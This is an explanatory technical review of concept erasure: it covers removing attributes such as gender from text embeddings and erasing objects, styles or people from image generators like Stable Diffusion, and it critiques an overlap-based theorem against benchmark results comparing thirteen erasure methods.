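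In the biographies, 90% of women and 10% of men are nurses. If a classifier answers "nurse" for the same share r of both groups, it must be wrong about at least |0.9 − r| of the women and |0.1 − r| of the men. These add up to at least 0.8 for any r, and there are as many women as men, so the classifier is wrong at least 40% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to LEACE, because LEACE doesn't make predictions independent of gender. After the edit, a classifier that answers "nurse" whenever the profession number exceeds 0.5 is still always right.

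Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much of the whole embedding can survive. They measured information in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. If the edited embedding e is independent of the concept Z, then

I(e; x) ≤ H(x | Z)

The left side is the information that e keeps about the original embedding x. The right side is the uncertainty about x that remains once Z is known. In the example, x has 1.47 bits, 1 for gender and 0.47 for profession once gender is known, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 0.47 bits.

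In the example, an eraser can reach this limit by recording only whether profession and gender agree. But the result would be useless for predicting profession, as with the encoder of Simai and colleagues.

Chowdhury and colleagues derived the limit for a finite set of embeddings, each occurring in only one group. Their eraser reached this limit in simulations where the probabilities of one group's embeddings matched those of the other's, in any order. When the probabilities differed, it still erased the concept but kept less information. For real text embeddings, they had to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee was only approximate.

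Partial erasure also has a limit, which Calmon and colleagues proved in 2017. An embedding that keeps u bits about the original must reveal at least u − H(x | Z) bits about the concept. In the example, TC-LEACE keeps 1 bit, the profession, so it must reveal at least 0.53 bits about gender. It reveals exactly that much, so no edit that keeps 1 bit could reveal less.

Hiding every attribute except the task label is harder than hiding one. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that a representation with high utility for a task must reveal more about some other attribute than the task label does. The proof assumes that the input never determines the label with certainty, which is realistic when people disagree about labels. TC-LEACE does not conflict with this result because it protects only one chosen attribute.

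### Separating the costs

Akbari and colleagues used Obliviator to erase race, which they inferred from dialect, from embeddings of tweets labelled happy or sad. They varied how often each dialect appeared among the happy and sad tweets. When both dialects were equally common in each group, reducing the accuracy of predicting race to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by 0.9 points, from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell by 14.6 points, from 72.4% to 57.8%.

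The association explains why the loss of accuracy grew, but it may not explain the whole loss. If the test tweets had the same 80% skew, Zhao and Gordon's theorem would allow an accuracy of up to 70% with race fully erased. That figure assumes a classifier could otherwise be perfect, but this one misclassified more than a quarter of the tweets before erasure. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining loss a better eraser would avoid.

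The loss in task accuracy also depends on the embeddings. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from the same collection of real biographies using embeddings from BERT and from a much larger DeepSeek model. When they used profession labels to guide the erasure, accuracy on profession fell only slightly with the DeepSeek embeddings and much more with BERT's. Gender and profession are equally correlated in both cases, so BERT's extra loss comes from how it represents them.

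In the chest X-ray data, anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess from the association alone whether there is a tube, with an AUROC of 0.886, and no eraser can change that. Most of the linear probe's loss under LEACE came from trying to hide the tube across all patients. SPLINCE has the same goal, so using it instead changed the results for retrained linear classifiers by at most 0.009. Changing the goal avoided about three quarters of the loss, and no theorem shows that the remaining 0.042 is unavoidable. Embeddings that separate tubes from collapsed lungs more cleanly might reduce it, as might more X-rays that show a tube without a collapsed lung.

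## Erasing concepts from image generators

Developers may want to erase concepts from an image generator so that it doesn't produce nudity, imitate a living artist or depict a real person. Studies of erasure's side effects often use everyday objects such as horses, which software can recognise reliably. Ideally, a generator that no longer draws horses would still draw donkeys and jockeys.

### Three ways to erase a concept

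A closed-form edit calculates new weights from a formula, without any training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced an edit of this kind, called UCE, for Stable Diffusion. It changes the cross-attention layers, which carry information from the prompt into the picture. These layers turn each word's embedding into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and a value, which determines what the effect is. UCE finds the weights W that minimise

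Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

where W₀ holds the original weights. The first sum covers the concepts to erase. It pushes the output for each embedding cᵢ towards the output for a replacement cᵢ*, such as an empty prompt. The second sum covers concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay the same.

A toy example shows how this can damage a concept that nobody listed. Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for "horse", (0.8, 0.6) for "donkey" and (0.6, 0.8) for "zebra", and the original weights leave them unchanged. UCE can map "horse" to (0, 0) and keep "donkey" where it was. Only one set of weights does both, and it maps "zebra" to (1.07, 0.8), which points in the same direction as "donkey". Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so an edit can protect many more concepts before this happens.

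In the original tests on ten kinds of object, UCE lowered the share of images that showed the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6%. Accuracy on the other nine objects rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. The ten objects included a French horn, a golf ball and a parachute, which look very different, so the test could not measure how erasing an object affects others that resemble it.

Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, which uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. When the prompt names the unwanted concept c, the new model learns to predict the noise

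ε₀ − η(ε_c − ε₀)

where ε₀ is the frozen model's prediction without a prompt, ε_c is its prediction for the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. If the frozen model predicts 0.3 at some point without a prompt and 0.5 for "horse", the new target with η = 1 is 0.1. The prompt "horse" then steers the image away from horses.

The side effects of erasing a concept depend on which layers the developer trains. When researchers erased Van Gogh's style by training only the cross-attention layers, they mainly affected prompts that named him. Training the other layers also removed parts of his style from images in other artists' styles.

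A third approach leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model generates an image. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, developed SLD to suppress content such as nudity and violence. A generator normally predicts the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. SLD also predicts the noise for the unwanted concept and subtracts its effect:

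ε₀ + s[(ε_p − ε₀) − μ(ε_c − ε₀)]

Here ε_p is the prediction for the user's prompt, s is the strength of the prompt, and μ is the strength of the correction. SLD sets μ to 0 wherever the prompt does not push the image towards the concept. With ε₀ = 0.3, ε_p = 0.4, ε_c = 0.5, s = 2 and μ = 1, the correction changes the result from 0.5 to 0.1. Other methods of this kind alter the prompt's embedding or switch off sparse autoencoder features.

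### Measuring how much concepts overlap

The previous section described limits that come from correlations in the data. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (September 2026) argued that image generators are also limited by overlap between concepts inside the model.

They recorded the output of one cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through the 50 denoising steps, and averaged it over the picture. A concept's activation region is the set of these averages for all prompts whose images show the concept. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

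κ = volume(R_target ∩ R_others) / volume(R_target)

R_others is the union of the regions of all other concepts, where every region is extended to include the points within a distance ρ of it. κ is 0 when the target's region doesn't overlap with R_others and 1 when R_others covers it completely.

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimated κ from 50 prompts per concept. For each target, they started with ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated concepts, and kept the neighbours whose average activations were closest to the target's. They then counted how many of the target's 50 activations were near any neighbour's activation. Two activations counted as near if they were no further apart, measured by cosine, than two typical activations of the target.

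The estimate for horses was 0.81. Mares alone covered 78% of the horse activations, and adding ponies raised this to 81%. Adding donkeys, zebras and three other neighbours did not raise it further, although donkeys on their own covered 41%. The estimate for castles was only 0.27, even though they had six neighbours, including fortresses and palaces.

These values vary by layer and step. The estimate for castles was 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. In five other layers, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.39. The order of the five main targets was more stable, so the ranking is more informative than any single value.

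### The bound on erasure

The theorem relates two quantities. The first, ε, is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model draws the target. The second, γ, is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average. According to the theorem,

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

where L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit.

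The proof begins with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. After the edit, the probability of a horse is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε. The activations must therefore have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Wang and colleagues estimated L at 0.174, so with ε = 0.05 the distance is at least 5.5.

Prompts about other concepts whose activations lie in the overlap are assumed to move at least as far. If these prompts make up a share κ of all prompts about other concepts, the average movement is at least κ times this distance. That gives 0.81 × 5.5 = 4.4 for horses and 0.27 × 5.5 = 1.5 for castles. Perfect erasure must therefore change the activations for other concepts whenever κ is above 0.

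### Does the proof hold?

The last step of the proof has a gap. κ is a share of the horse region, but the proof requires a share of the prompts about other concepts, and the two can differ greatly. The main tests used 65 concepts. Suppose each of the 64 concepts other than "horse" has 50 prompts, and only the seven neighbours of "horse" come near its region. Even if all 350 neighbour prompts lie in the overlap, they are only 11% of the 3,200 prompts, and the bound falls from 4.4 to 0.6. Adding unrelated concepts such as teapots would lower the bound further, but adding concepts can never lower κ.

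Wang and colleagues fill this gap by also assuming that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap, which they call mass-volume regularity. They say this holds if each concept's activations are spread about evenly over its region, but other concepts, including teapots, would also need to have on average 81% of their regions inside the horse region.

Without this assumption, the theorem still implies that perfect erasure must cause some movement elsewhere, provided the other assumptions hold and some prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. But κ no longer determines how large that movement must be. A direct estimate of the share of donkey prompts inside the horse region would be more useful for judging its size.

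The proof also assumes that L exists. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by changing the prompt given to the original model, whereas the proof compares the original and edited models on the same prompt. An edit to later layers could stop the model from drawing horses without changing the activations at the measured layer. SEOT, which alters the prompt's embedding, had no measurable effect on the activations at one layer they examined, yet it removed castles from 98% of images.

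Another assumption is that every prompt with activations in the horse region has to move, even if it asks for a donkey. Erasing horses requires changing only the prompts that produce horses. If L exists, two prompts with identical activations are equally likely to produce a horse, so a donkey prompt that exactly matched a horse prompt would produce horses too, and changing it would be part of the erasure. The important cases are donkey prompts that are close to horse prompts but don't match them. The proof extends the minimum movement to these prompts "by continuity", but an edit can affect "donkey" less than "horse".

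Measurements support the general idea that edits spread to neighbouring concepts. For all six methods tested on horses, activations moved further for neighbours than for unrelated concepts. With a method called TRUST, the average movement was 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbours and 3.1 for unrelated concepts.

However, how far a method moves the activations of neighbouring concepts is a poor measure of how much it damages their images. When the target was castles, ESD moved these activations by 128 units and STEREO, another fine-tuning method, moved them by 76. Yet ESD preserved 83% of the model's original accuracy on the neighbouring concepts, while STEREO preserved only 32%.

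Wang and colleagues also found that STEREO's movement was almost proportional to κ, as the theorem predicts for a method that does the least possible damage. The values of L implied by the five targets were all between 0.0032 and 0.0035. But they measured κ and the movement in different layers. With their κ estimates for the layer where they measured the movement, the implied values range from 0.0015 to 0.0050, which is much weaker support for the theorem.

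### Results for thirteen methods

The experiments show a trade-off even if the theorem doesn't explain its size. Wang and colleagues erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to label the new images. In the table, "erased" is the percentage of images from prompts naming the target that CLIP did not label as the target. "Neighbours preserved" is CLIP's accuracy on images of neighbours, as a percentage of its accuracy before the edit. Both are averages over the five targets, except for SAeUron, whose averages exclude castles.

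| Method | Type | Erased | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | closed-form | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| RECE | closed-form | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| ESD | fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| EDiff | fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| TRUST | fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tuning | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| STEREO | fine-tuning | 99.8 | 18.0 |
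| SEOT | during generation | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| SAeUron | during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SAFREE | during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |

No method exceeded 90% erasure while keeping more than 80% of its accuracy on neighbours. TRUST came closest. STEREO's erasure figure seems slightly too high, because its results for the five targets average 98.5%. The type of method mattered less than how aggressively it erased the target. For example, SLD and SEOT both work during generation, but SLD erased far more and did far more damage.

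AdvUnlearn and STEREO are designed to resist attempts to restore the erased concept. Their results for each target show how damage varied with κ. ESD is included for comparison. The last three columns give the percentage of accuracy on neighbours that each method preserved.

| Target | κ | Neighbours | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
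| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

For STEREO and AdvUnlearn, preservation fell steadily as κ rose. ESD did not follow this pattern, but it also erased only 75% of dogs, compared with 94.5% of bears. Because five targets are few and four have similar κ values, the researchers also tested STEREO and three other methods on snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and STEREO's preservation is −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed. This is reasonable evidence that κ helps predict the damage from aggressive erasure.

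Three of the results reported for single targets passed both thresholds: SEOT and AdvUnlearn for castles, and ESD for snakes. These two targets had the lowest κ, so before choosing a method, a developer could estimate κ to see whether clean erasure is likely to be possible.

The evidence from newer models is thin. On SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the researchers tested only ESD, on three targets, and preservation again fell as κ rose. On FLUX, ESD preserved 36–41% of accuracy on neighbours and 95–99% on unrelated concepts. But the κ estimate for FLUX was close to 1 even between an airplane and a teapot, so nobody has tested whether damage in that model increases with overlap. All the targets were objects, which leaves artistic styles, real people and harmful content untested.

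### Which neighbours should survive?

Many of the "neighbours" are examples of the target concept. Puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers are all dogs, so a model from which dogs have been fully erased should not draw any of them. STEREO's score of 1.8 for dogs may therefore reflect thorough erasure more than collateral damage. Mares, stallions and foals are likewise horses, and mares account for most of the estimated κ for horses.

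*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) uses stricter definitions. It counts kittens as part of "cat", so a good eraser should remove them but leave tigers and cheetahs. Erasure still clearly damaged look-alikes. CLIP recognised them in 85.0% of images before erasure. Afterwards, the figure was 64–66% for four of the five methods tested and 82.7% for UCE, which erased its targets least thoroughly.

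Erasing castles also damaged concepts that should have survived. STEREO preserved only 32% of accuracy on neighbouring concepts such as cathedrals and palaces, most of which are not castles. Wang and colleagues give no separate scores for donkeys and zebras, but their example images show that STEREO ruined donkeys after it erased horses.

### Look-alikes and usual surroundings

The connection between horses and jockeys clearly comes from co-occurrence, because they often appear together but look nothing alike. Co-occurrence is a less clear explanation for the connection between horses and donkeys, which look alike and appear in similar places but seldom share a caption.

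An erased concept can reappear in generated images when the prompt names only its usual surroundings. Wang and colleagues measured this indirect recovery using words that often accompany each concept in LAION captions. Before erasure, the concept appeared in an average of 58.7% of images generated from such prompts, ranging from 9.5% for castles to 96.0% for cats. After erasure, the average was 24.5% with SEOT, 10.5% with UCE, 3.5% with STEREO and 0.5% with SLD.

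The researchers describe indirect recovery and damage to neighbours as two symptoms of overlapping regions. But their estimate of κ compares horses only with other animals, not with jockeys or saddles, so it does not measure how strongly a target depends on its surroundings. They also did not test whether a model can still draw a jockey after horses have been erased.

Amara and colleagues come closer to testing this with pairs that people usually mention together, such as the sun and the moon. They erased one member of each pair and checked whether the model could still draw the other. The table compares the results with those for look-alikes, as the percentage of images that CLIP recognised correctly:

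| Method | Look-alikes | Usual partners |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 57.5 |

Concepts that often appear with the erased one were damaged about as much as concepts that look like it, and with Receler they were damaged more. This suggests that co-occurrence can also spread damage, but some of the co-occurring concepts may also look alike, such as the sun and the moon, which are both bright discs in the sky. Erasing horses and then asking for a jockey on foot would better separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of visual similarity.

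*GrOCE* (2025) criticises earlier erasers for ignoring both kinds of connection. It proposes a graph that records which concepts are similar, which belong to the same category and which occur together, so that an eraser can take each into account.

### Other side effects

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, August 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion with 5,056 prompts. The prompts combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". The researchers checked the results with CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

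Erasing a concept did more damage to concepts closer to it. For example, after the researchers erased "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. Across all the concepts that erasure should have left intact, CLIP's accuracy fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. That is a much larger loss than Wang and colleagues found for unrelated concepts, where UCE preserved 99% of the original accuracy. Saha and colleagues' prompts include concepts closely related to the target and often specify several attributes, which may explain much of the difference.

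Erasing a broad category often left its members intact. After the researchers erased "vehicle", the models still generated cars and bicycles. For most of the 11 categories, when the prompt asked for a member of the erased category, more than 80% of the images still showed something in that category. Saha and colleagues count this as a failure, whereas the tests by Wang and colleagues give a method a higher score if the model can still generate a labrador after "dog" is erased. A developer has to decide which result is correct for the intended use before comparing the two sets of scores.

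An erased object's attributes could also move to something else in the picture. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, the edited model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. According to CLIP, the object that should have stayed unchanged had the other object's attribute in 35% of images before erasure and 52–61% afterwards. CLIP often assigns attributes to the wrong object, as with the purple lemons, but the three other models gave similar figures.

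The researchers also examined which parts of the picture responded to the erased word. The word's attention stayed concentrated in one area when erasure succeeded, but spread over irrelevant parts of the picture when erasure failed and the object still appeared. This correlation doesn't show that the spread caused the failure.

### Protecting nearby concepts

Erasing only what distinguishes a target concept from its neighbours can reduce the damage to those neighbours. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, attribute much of this damage to methods that don't separate the target's identity from the visual structure it shares with other concepts. Their method, CARE, calculates which direction to remove using a small set of concepts that should be preserved.

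The toy embeddings show why this can't avoid the trade-off entirely. The part of "horse", (1, 0), that lies along "donkey", (0.8, 0.6), is (0.64, 0.48). If an eraser removes only the rest of "horse", "donkey" stays the same, but 80% of the length of "horse" remains. CARE has a setting that controls the balance between erasing the target and preserving other concepts.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that even an edit limited to the part of the picture that contains the target can weaken closely related categories, because choosing where to erase doesn't determine which concepts to preserve.

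In October 2026, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, proposed limiting how far the target can move. Their method pushes the target's representation away from its original position, but only until the cosine similarity between the two falls to a chosen value. It also pulls the target towards a more general concept, such as "person" for a celebrity. The pull adds the penalty

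max(m − sim(new target, general concept) / sim(old target, general concept), 0)

where sim is cosine similarity and m is the share of the original similarity to keep, which the researchers set at 0.40. If a celebrity's original similarity to "person" is 0.9, the penalty applies only when it falls below 0.36.

The researchers tested whether the model could still generate other celebrities and artistic styles after erasure, using names that were not in the method's training data. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method balanced erasure and preservation better than seven earlier methods, including UCE, ESD and STEREO, when the targets were celebrities, styles, and commercial characters or products. For nudity, it did about as well as the best of them. Chatthee and colleagues found that earlier methods could preserve everyday scenes but still damaged concepts close to the target, such as Will Smith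 when the target was Barack Obama.
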